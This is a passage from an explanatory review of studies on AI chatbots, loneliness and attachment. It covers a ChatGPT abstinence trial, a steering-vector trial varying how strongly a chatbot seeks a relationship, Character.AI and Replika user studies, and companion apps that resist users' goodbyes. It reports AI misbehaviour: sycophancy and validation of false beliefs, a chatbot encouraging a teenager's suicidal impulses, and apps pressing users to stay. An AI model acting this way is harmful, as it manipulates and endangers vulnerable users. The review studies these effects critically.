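People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely during the break, relative to the one-day group, than newer users did, which fits the idea that habits change slowly. But participants' daily minutes of AI use made no difference. If time with a chatbot caused the loneliness that Fang and colleagues observed among heavy users, one would expect the heaviest users to gain most from stopping. The comparison is rough, because the Stanford participants estimated their own minutes and many people do that badly.

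### Payment, expectations and dropout

Participants in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus if they complied, while those in the one-day group earned $5.71. The extra $74 might have paid for a few evenings out or made people feel better about the two weeks. But if the money made people feel better, it should also have improved their mood, which did not change significantly. The Facebook experiment had a similar gap in pay between its groups.

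Participants' expectations may also have affected the results, because everyone knew how long they had gone without AI. The control group's one-day break reduces this problem but does not remove it. If participants had only wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported better moods and greater well-being too. But expectations specifically about loneliness and social contact could still explain the pattern.

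Zhao and colleagues measured social support with a Lubben scale, which counts relatives and friends. Those numbers should not change much in two weeks, so part of the improvement may reflect a change in how participants felt about their friends or thought about the questions, rather than a larger network.

Two weeks after the break, the people who had abstained for longer also reported using AI 0.43 SD less than the others. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded use was not significant. Participants may have exaggerated how much they had cut down, but the estimate from the records is too imprecise to confirm this, and the records do not cover other assistants.

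In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with only 74% in the one-day group, probably because the one-day group had less money at stake. Two weeks later, 442 of the original 625 people responded, or 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group. Another 34 responses from the one-day group would have made these rates equal. If those 34 people had been 0.5 SD less lonely than the people in their group who did respond, the group's average loneliness would have been 0.07 SD lower, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk from 0.16 to about 0.09 SD. If the missing people were lonelier than those who responded, the true difference would be larger than 0.16 SD.

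The researchers corrected statistically for missing answers, but the corrections rely on what they knew about the people who left. Such corrections cannot fully account for a sociable participant who became too busy to fill in surveys. An OpenAI grant helped to pay participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis, and the result is not favourable to ChatGPT.

### Less AI or less screen time

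Some participants attributed their better social lives to spending less time on their devices, which gave them more free time or fewer distractions. This explanation appeared in 9.2% of the written answers, slightly more than the 7.7% that mentioned asking people instead of AI. Participants also described feeling more present and genuine in conversation, in 8.5% of answers. Blocking any absorbing website might have had these effects, in which case the harm comes from screen time rather than from AI in particular.

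Participants may not have reduced their total screen time by much, since Facebook users who logged off in 2020 spent most of the freed time on other apps. Zhao and colleagues do not report total screen time, so their results cannot settle the question. A third group that gave up a different website for the same number of minutes would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could also let people keep ChatGPT for solitary work, such as editing or coding, but ask them to go to another person for advice. If loneliness fell as much as in a complete break, the missing conversations with relatives and colleagues would be the likelier cause.

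## The British trial that varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

The Stanford trial could not show which of ChatGPT's features matter, because taking a break from it removes them all at once. Kirk and colleagues varied one feature, how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship. They made five versions of the same chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to openly affectionate, and just over 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People preferred the friendlier versions and grew more attached to them, though the preference weakened over the weeks. By the end, people who had talked to the friendlier versions had about the same emotional and social health as those who had talked to the colder ones.

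### How a steering vector works

Relationship-seeking is chatbot behaviour that encourages users to form a bond with the chatbot. In this trial it included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. Developers usually produce such behaviour with written instructions to the model, but users can override these through conversation. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, to vary this behaviour.

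A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers before choosing the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength. At +1 the software adds the whole vector, at −1 it subtracts it, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. Suppose a model had only three activations, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the vector were (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). A multiplier of +0.5 would give (2.2, −0.9, 0.2), and −1 would give (1.6, −1.2, 1.1). The later layers work from the altered numbers, which makes a warm reply more or less likely.

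To find the right vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of prompts, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. Training then adjusted the vector, but not Llama itself, using a comparison that can be simplified to:

score = log(warm reply's probability with the vector ÷ without it) − log(cold reply's probability with the vector ÷ without it)

If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Training raises this score when the software adds the vector and lowers it when the software subtracts the vector, so the same vector can shift the chatbot towards warm or cold replies.

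The researchers tested the method by simulating users who asked the chatbot, midway through a conversation, to act more like a tool. Models that had only written instructions to be friendly dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, which nearly erased the difference. Strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25 points. Unsteered Llama was as easy to redirect as the instructed models, so participants with λ at 0 could have changed their chatbot's manner. The main results therefore compare the two positive settings with the two negative ones.

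The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, report a similar link in chatbots retrained to sound warmer, which were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from flattery rather than from humour or apparent affection.

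### Five versions, two topics and a memory

The trial randomly assigned each participant a multiplier (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), a topic (either emotional and personal matters or debates about British policy), and a chatbot with or without access to their earlier conversations. Each session lasted 5 to 10 minutes, and 89% of participants completed the study.

In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,506 people from the same pool to have a single conversation and answer the final survey a month later. They did not randomly assign people between this study and the month-long one, so any difference in results between the two could reflect differences in who took part. Comparisons between friendly and cold versions within either study don't have this problem.

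### The appeal of a friendly chatbot faded

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and how likeable they found the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first conversation, and 4 points higher by the twentieth.

With each session, people liked the friendly versions less, by 0.17 points, and the cold versions more, by 0.19 points. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these trends narrow the gap by 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 6.8 points, and slightly more than half of that comes from people warming to the cold versions. Participants rated the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful all month.

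Emotional topics followed a similar pattern. At first, people who discussed them rated the chatbot 2.7 points more engaging than people who discussed politics did, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session and at that rate would have disappeared after about 12 sessions. Over the whole month, they rated it 4.3 points less helpful than the politics group did.

These results matter for any company that trains its chatbot on users' approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because such ratings usually come from single interactions. A company comparing a friendly version with a cold one on new users would find an 11-point advantage for the friendly one, nearly three times the advantage the same users would report a month later. Early ratings exaggerate how much people prefer the friendly version, but they still correctly show which version people prefer, since the friendly one was ahead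 even after 20 sessions. If the trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 12 more sessions, though it could also have levelled off.

### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, asking participants each week how sad they felt when conversations with the chatbot ended.

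On a 100-point scale, separation distress was 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones. It rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster for people with friendlier versions. Participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, though one would expect it to rise in a deepening friendship.

The distress grew mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, which weakens it as evidence of a growing need. Some of them may have been reacting to the ending, as people can even when they only moderately enjoyed something.

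The researchers also wanted evidence that did not rely on self-reported feelings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session study. The odds of saying goodbye doubled, from 0.39 to 0.78. Kirk and colleagues describe this as people being twice as likely to say goodbye, but the share who did so rose by a little over half.

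People said goodbye most often to moderately friendly versions, but many also said goodbye to the coldest version, possibly out of curiosity about how it would respond. As a result, friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall in how often people said goodbye. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

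A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot also increased people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. A single conversation with one had no detectable effect a month later. Participants who had felt sadder when conversations ended were more likely to want AI companionship afterwards, but someone who forms bonds easily would score high on both questions even if the sadness did not increase the later demand. Random assignment supports the conclusion that a relationship-seeking chatbot increased both the sadness and the demand. A speaker presenting the trial in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* went further than this evidence in concluding that these relationships lead to "self reinforcement loops of attachment and separation distress".

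If wanting can grow while liking fades, people might keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less and less. A company could not then correct its quick approval ratings simply by tracking return visits instead. The trial could not test this because participants were paid to return.

### Moderate friendliness had the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment, demand for future companionship and the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend all peaked at a multiplier of +0.5. At +1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. The researchers described this pattern with a curve:

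outcome = baseline + aλ + bλ² + cλ³

For most outcomes, a was positive while b and c were negative. With invented values of 12, −5 and −5, the three terms add up to 6 − 1.25 − 0.625 at λ = 0.5, or about 4.1 points above the baseline. At λ = 1, where the chatbot is friendlier, they add up to 12 − 5 − 5, or only 2 points, because the two negative terms cancel most of the gain from the first.

Kirk and colleagues compare the reaction to the friendliest version with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Garbled replies probably don't explain the reaction, since the replies stayed coherent at every setting in a preliminary study with 297 people. The trial included no settings between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1, so the true peak could lie on either side of +0.5.

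The belief that AI systems really are conscious kept rising with the multiplier rather than peaking. It was 4.9 points higher among people who had used relationship-seeking versions, although most participants still rejected it.

To find out where commercial products fall on this scale, the team gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded every reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama with a multiplier of 0.27, closer to the setting with the strongest effects than to the coldest or friendliest setting.

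In the team's earlier tests, raising the multiplier by 1 added about 2.4 points to a similar grade, so the annual rise roughly matches adding 0.4 to the multiplier. At that pace, the typical model would have passed +0.5 during 2026. It may not have, because companies were already changing course in 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as less effusive than GPT-4o.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Many of the prompts were designed to bring out relationship-seeking, so they are not typical of what people ask. The researchers also tested the models through a developer interface, whereas companies often give the chatbots in their own apps further instructions about tone. Models with the same grade could still affect users differently, since a more capable model might be better at holding a conversation at the same level of warmth.

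### Working out the number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting, then sorted participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers treat the combination of falling liking and rising wanting as a sign that dependency may be forming. To express how much a friendly chatbot increases it, they borrowed a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. This is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be harmed than would have been otherwise:

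number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk among exposed people − risk among unexposed people)

For every 20 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference in risk of about 5 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.32, this implies that roughly 26% of the relationship-seeking group and 21% of the relationship-avoiding group showed the pattern.

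Companionship usually combines a friendly manner with personal subjects. When the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version of the chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the number needed to harm fell to 12. Roughly 26% of the first group showed the pattern, against 18% of the second, so about 18 of every 26 people who showed it in the first group would probably have done so anyway.

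The estimates are imprecise. Calculating back from the reported p-value of 0.012 for the figure of 20 gives a plausible range of about 1 to 9 percentage points for the difference in risk, or about 11 to 150 for the number needed to harm.

"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, not its size, so it includes someone who found the chatbot slightly less fun by the end and was slightly sad to lose it. Kirk and colleagues also checked the size of the trends and found that the gap between wanting and liking widened more in the companionship conditions. That supports the claim that the groups differed, but it does not show that anyone in them was dependent.

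Clinicians set a stricter standard for attachment and addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review which concluded that none of 12 studies of robots and chatbots had demonstrated true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Under classic attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring the world and miss it when it is gone. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. The British trial measured sadness at parting and some forms of reliance, but its participants talked to the chatbot for ten minutes a day on a schedule set by researchers, so they had little opportunity to lose control.

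### No benefit to health, and no detectable harm from friendliness

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. Many of the answers overlapped, so Kirk and colleagues combined them into two scores. The emotional health score mainly reflected depression, anxiety and well-being. The score for social health came mainly from an eight-question UCLA Loneliness Scale and a Lubben scale of social contacts.

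| Comparison at the end of the month | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health, friendly versus cold | −0.02 SD | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health, friendly versus cold | +0.05 SD | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Emotional health, emotional versus political topics | −0.09 SD | −0.17 to −0.02 |

Friendliness had no detectable effect on either score. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large benefit or harm over four weeks. They do not rule out a change in loneliness alone, because a combined score could stay the same if people felt lonelier but reported more contacts.

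Conversations with friendly versions improved people's mood at the time by 2.9 points more than conversations with cold ones. The improvement shrank by 0.12 points per session, or more than 2 points over the month. But in the week-long Harvard experiment, the relief stayed about the same after the first day.

Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made no difference to participants' emotional or social health. Participants did notice the memory: 84% of those who had it thought their chatbot was personalised, compared with 33% of the others. But even without memory, friendly versions seemed more personalised than cold ones. A friendly manner may have given people some of the feeling of being remembered, which could explain why real memory added so little.

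The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. Both groups talked to the same chatbots on the same schedule, so the difference must come from the topic. This fits the French trial's finding on depression and removes one doubt about it, since that trial had no group using AI just as regularly for an impersonal task.

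Compared with people in the single-session study, who talked to the chatbot once, those who discussed politics with it for a month had better emotional health by 0.16 SD, while those who discussed emotional matters were no different. Kirk and colleagues infer that people who have emotional conversations miss out on a benefit they could have had from talking about something else.

Debating government policy with a chatbot seems unlikely to be so good for people. If the month-long study attracted people whose emotional health was already improving, the conversations may not have caused the politics group's gain, and the emotional conversations would then have done slight harm. The researchers adjusted for people's health at the start, but this would not remove a difference in how their lives were changing, and only random assignment between the two studies could have settled the question.

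### What a null result for loneliness means

The trial found no effect on social health, which is hard to reconcile with warnings that relationship-seeking chatbots isolate their users. If the friendly versions had replaced friends, the social health of the people who used them should have been worse.

The month-long trial could not test whether chatbots in general make people lonelier, because everyone in it talked to an AI. If every version had made people equally lonely, comparing friendly versions with cold ones would have found no difference. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with giving it up, and found that people became less lonely without it. Both results could be correct if loneliness depends on how much people use AI rather than how warmly it replies.

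Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use may cause harm by crowding out healthier activities. Their trial could hardly have detected this, because sessions of 5 to 10 minutes take up too little of the day. The participants were also a cross-section of British adults, most of whom had not been using AI for company, and serious dependence in a small minority would barely change the averages.

Lonelier participants had mixed reactions. People with worse social health at the start found the chatbots less engaging, by 2.9 points for each standard deviation, but were more interested in future AI companionship, by 3.2 points. Heavy users of AI were 19.9 points more interested than people who had rarely or never used it. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether any group was especially sensitive to the combination of a friendly chatbot and emotional topics, and none was significant after correction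 for the number of tests. Lonely people and heavy users seem to respond more strongly to chatbots of every kind, although a trial needs far more participants to detect differences in sensitivity between groups than to detect an overall effect.

The trial also used Llama-3.1-70B, a model released in July 2024 that was much smaller than the leading models even when the trial took place. The team needed a model whose internal calculations they could alter, which ruled out the most advanced commercial systems. A more capable chatbot might keep people interested for longer, so the fading appeal could be partly a reaction to Llama's limitations. It might also give better advice, and so do more for people's health than any of the five versions did.

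## Character.AI: users followed for a year

Participants in the trials talked to chatbots because researchers asked them to, and for a few weeks at most. Research on people who choose a companion app and stay for months or years has mostly relied on surveys, and the most detailed ones cover Character.AI. People who used it mainly for company had lower well-being than other users. In a follow-up about a year later, heavier users also spent less time with other people. Unhappy people may simply be more likely to seek out chatbots, and the later studies only partly rule this out.

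### The product and its legal troubles

Character.AI's chatbots play characters such as cartoon heroes, romantic partners, mentors and therapists. Users pick bots that other users have made or create their own by specifying a name, a personality and rules of behaviour. The app has more than 20 million monthly users, according to a court filing by American states described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

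Several families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). One of the teenagers was a 14-year-old who died after his chatbot encouraged him to act on suicidal impulses, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). The company then limited under-18s to two hours a day, banned them from open-ended chats and began phasing out their access. Kentucky also sued in January 2026, alleging that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material (Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026)).

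Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. Forty attorneys general have asked for protections for children in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). If no buyer will keep the platform running, the company will close it (Character.AI, *An Update on Character.ai*, 2026), and its users will all lose their characters at once, much as GPT-4o's users lost theirs.

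The surveys of Character.AI users enrolled only adults, so they cannot test the families' claims.

### People who came for company

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, half of them for over a year. The study, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also drew on 4,664 conversations that 237 participants donated.

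Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with a chatbot. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated conversations and played out romantic scenes in 68.0%. Some of those scenes were probably storytelling. Participants also chose which conversations to donate, so these percentages may not reflect their chats as a whole.

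Zhang and colleagues measured well-being by averaging ratings of six statements, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. Only one statement, "I feel lonely", was about loneliness, so the results concern general well-being rather than loneliness in particular.

After adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and intensity of app use, people who came mainly for company scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than people who came for entertainment, curiosity or productivity. The six-item score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the gap is roughly 0.36 SD. People who described a chatbot as a companion scored 0.32 points lower than those who did not. Donors with a larger share of companionship conversations also had lower well-being, so the finding holds for all three ways of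 identifying companionship.

Heavy use by itself was associated with higher well-being. The researchers measured intensity with seven questions about time spent, the number of chatbots the person confided in, and attitudes such as pride in using them. Among people who came for other reasons, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.30 points more well-being. Cheerful people may be more willing to say they are proud of a hobby, which would explain some of this association.

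Zhang and colleagues report that the gap in well-being between company-seekers and other users was wider among intensive users. It was about 0.09 points among people one SD below average intensity and 0.71 points among people one SD above. The gap widened because other users had higher well-being the more intensively they used the app (0.30 points per SD), while company-seekers' well-being was about the same at every level of use (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 points per SD).

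Among users seeking company, each additional standard deviation of willingness to disclose personal matters to the chatbot was associated with 0.30 points less well-being, compared with 0.08 points more among other users. Of the donated conversations in which people revealed most, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". People with such troubles were probably unhappy before they confided in the chatbot, which may explain why company-seekers who were more willing to disclose had lower well-being.

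The findings on intensity and disclosure both come from a question about people's main reason for using the app, and only about 133 participants gave companionship as theirs. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead.

### The role of friends and family

Participants also said how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were more willing to confide in chatbots and slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company. Someone one standard deviation below the average was about 3 percentage points more likely to name company as their main reason. Single people were slightly less likely to name it than people in relationships. Similarly, Hoibian found that French people with an AI lover were no more likely than others to be single.

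Having people to confide in was much more strongly linked to well-being than the reason for using the app. Each standard deviation increase in network size was associated with about half a point more well-being. When the model adjusted for network size instead of intensity, the gap between people who used the app for company and other users was 0.22 points, less than half the original estimate. The result therefore depends heavily on which differences between users the researchers adjust for.

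Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between company-seekers and other users was about the same whatever the size of a person's network, and a formal test ruled out all but a small difference. Company-seekers with few friends therefore fared neither relatively well, as they should have if chatbots made up for missing friends, nor especially badly, as they should have if chatbots did most damage to isolated people.

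*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. For intense use in general, however, the paper found that each SD of intensity went with about 0.36 points more well-being among people with small networks and 0.14 points more among people with large ones. Zhang and colleagues interpret these numbers as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of having friends. The numbers could equally mean that heavy use helps people with few friends more, and a single survey is not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

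### The same users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate selection from harm by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and following up with 439 of them after an average of twelve months.

By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, with about twice the odds for each standard deviation increase in intensity. People who had come mainly for company were no more likely to have continued than anyone else, which counts against the idea that seeking company keeps people using chatbots.

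Among the 331 who continued, the number who mentioned companionship in their own descriptions rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). People who used chatbots intensively at the start also used them more for company a year later, even after adjustment for how much they had done so before. Both results fit Shi and colleagues' account, in which people slip into emotional reliance without seeking it.

To test whether chatbots displace human contact, the researchers linked three things: how engaged people were with chatbots, how much time they spent with others in person, and their well-being. They then multiplied the two links in the chain:

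indirect association = (engagement with time in person) × (time in person with well-being) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

A person one SD more engaged than average therefore spent 0.17 SD less time with other people, and this reduction in contact was associated with 0.02 SD lower well-being. The results for companionship use and for confiding in chatbots were also about −0.02 SD. A group's average well-being would drop by this much if one person in six lowered one of their six answers by one step.

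Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that reduced contact with people "mainly" explains why engaged users had lower well-being, but their figures do not support this. For intensity, in-person time accounted for 0.02 SD of the association and left 0.06 SD unexplained. The unexplained part was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that does not show it was zero. Among people who were still using chatbots, it was 0.11 SD and clearly significant. If the association does reflect harm, most of that harm must have come from something other than lost time with friends.

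The follow-up partly addresses the selection objection because the analysis adjusted for well-being at the first survey. The later difference therefore cannot be explained simply by heavy users being unhappier from the start. But, as in the MIT trial, events after the first survey could have affected both chatbot use and well-being. Participants also reported their current chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which changed first.

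Chatbot use at the first survey would be a better test, because it came before whatever happened during the year. Once the researchers accounted for later use, initial intensity of use had almost no association with later well-being (−0.03 SD, p = 0.51). They also replaced the later measure of use with simulated values for earlier in the year. The association stayed negative but shrank as the simulated dates got closer to the first survey.

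The study also cannot show that anyone's social life declined, because the first survey did not measure time spent with others. Some heavy users may have been seeing few people all along.

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the follow-up. Most had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them, so relatively few can have refused to take part again because of their feelings about chatbots. However, intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but if many of the missing people were heavy users who were doing well, the results would still make heavy use look more harmful than it is.

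### Loneliness and chatbot use in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for a year. This is the study that 404 Media described. Participants answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, so the researchers could check whether a rise in chatbot use came before or after a rise in loneliness.

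They measured loneliness in two ways, with different results.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more social chatbot use later? | Did social chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes, four months later |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant effect |

Selection therefore has support on both measures and harm on only one. Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the Canadian trial with first-year students, told the Association for Psychological Science that she would expect this, because the broader measure reflects a person's stable view of their place among others, which a few months of chatting should not change much. This is plausible, but answers to a single question are also more easily affected by how someone feels that day. Folk and Dunn did not plan the analyses in advance and warn against drawing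 strong conclusions from them.

Even if chatbot use came first, something else, such as a failing marriage, could have led to both the use and the later loneliness. The randomised French trial is therefore stronger evidence of harm, but Folk and Dunn show a similar pattern among people who decided for themselves when to use a chatbot.

### What Replika users wrote before and after

Another way to deal with selection is to compare new users with similar people who did not take up a chatbot. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study led from the Finnish university that did this with the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users. The researchers analysed each person's language for a year before and a year after the first post that mentioned using the app.

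As an invented example, suppose that signs of loneliness rose from 4% to 7% of posts among Replika users, and from 4% to 5% among similar people who did not mention the app. A rise of one point would probably have happened anyway, so the other two points might be due to Replika. Aalto's account gives no effect sizes, but the actual result had the same direction. After users first mentioned the app, their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. Users also wrote more about their relationships.

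Aalto University overstates the study by calling it one of the first long-term causal examinations of AI companions. In the team's interviews with 18 users, people often said they had turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot account for a bereavement the week before someone installed the app. A comparison with people who had suffered a similar loss but not taken up a companion would be more convincing.

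Reddit posts also have limits as evidence. People who post about Replika may feel more strongly about it than most users do, and they may have started using it long before their first post. After joining a forum about companions, they might also write more openly about loneliness because others there do, without being any lonelier.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks that a companion's undemanding support makes human relationships seem harder by comparison, until people "stop reaching out". Interviews can suggest that this happens but cannot show how common it is. Some interviewees practised difficult conversations with the chatbot, for instance before talking to a supervisor, which could make human contact easier.

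### Do companions widen social inequality?

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, three researchers in Singapore, argue in a September 2026 paper that AI companions may widen social inequality by helping sociable people and harming isolated ones. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) sets out their reasoning. People with strong ties use a companion as a supplement, for example to rehearse a hard conversation or to calm down until a friend is free, while people without such ties use it as a substitute. The isolated users then get less practice with others, their social skills decline, and human company becomes harder to find.

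The researchers call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, a phrase used in earlier internet research. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut, who later worked on both Character.AI studies, found small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users. By 2002 these had largely disappeared. But in a second sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. SmarterArticles adds that even a withdrawn user of a 1990s chat room was talking to other people, whereas someone talking to an AI companion is not.

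The Singapore paper reports no new experiment, so its argument depends on the existing evidence it organises. Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for company, as the argument requires. But the well-being of company-seekers, compared with that of other users, was no lower among people with few friends than among people with many.

Inequality could still grow if companionship harmed everyone equally and isolated people used it more. The first Character.AI survey allows a rough estimate of this effect, assuming that the whole gap of 0.48 points is harm caused by seeking company from chatbots. People one SD below the average network size were 3 percentage points more likely to seek company this way, so their well-being would fall by an extra 0.03 × 0.48 = 0.014 points on average. Companionship would therefore account for about 3% of the roughly 0.5-point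 disadvantage associated with their smaller networks.

This estimate covers only people who already use Character.AI. The true contribution would be larger if isolated people are much more likely to sign up. A loss of social skills might also take longer than a year to show. The argument also concerns access to mental health care, which the survey did not measure. Even so, there is little sign in the available data that companions are yet an important source of social inequality.

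### Users who say it helped

Many participants in the first Character.AI survey described benefits in their own words, including emotional support, better moods and less loneliness. Others mentioned excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from people. A 2024 study looked at 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. According to SmarterArticles, 90 per cent of them were lonely, and 30 said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

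Those 30 reports deserve weight because even a few prevented suicides would matter more than a tiny fall in average well-being. But they do not show how often Replika helps. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that some of the 30 would have recovered without Replika. People who tried it and felt worse may also have left within the month.

People can value an AI companion and still be lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who talked to AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond with it. Groups with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but group membership was only weakly associated with loneliness. People with close bonds also valued the AI for its usefulness, so the groups do not correspond to a choice between practical and emotional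 use.

The best evidence of a social benefit comes from an experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, who asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and that the chatbot's encouraging manner did not leave them disappointed with how it went. This supports the idea that chatbots can give people practice for human contact, at least when people use them for a specific task that ends with talking to a person.

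Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else, but should not replace proper meals. She also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people or isolate them further. The Chinese students who used Replika became less lonely over five months, which suggests that chatbots can help, but researchers have not yet run a large randomised trial of companions with severely lonely people.

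## Companion apps that try to stop users from leaving

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp said goodbye to the chatbots on six companion apps and recorded the replies. On five of the apps, more than a third of the replies pressed or tempted the user to stay. In a follow-up experiment, replies like these kept people in the conversation for 26 to 82 seconds longer on average.

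### Why a goodbye makes a good test

A long conversation with a chatbot is hard to interpret, because the user may simply be enjoying it. Someone who says goodbye has said they want to stop, so any attempt to change their mind is visible in the next reply. De Freitas points out in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a goodbye also gives the app notice that the user is about to leave, which tempts a company that earns money from engagement to delay them. Researchers can easily test for this by sending the same goodbyes to every app and comparing the results.

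According to the Gazette, users said goodbye to chatbots in about 11% to 20% of cases, depending on the data set, and more than half the time after longer conversations on some apps. The test therefore covers an important moment for people who treat the chatbot as company, but it doesn't cover what an app does when users close it without saying goodbye, such as sending them a notification an hour later.

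### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

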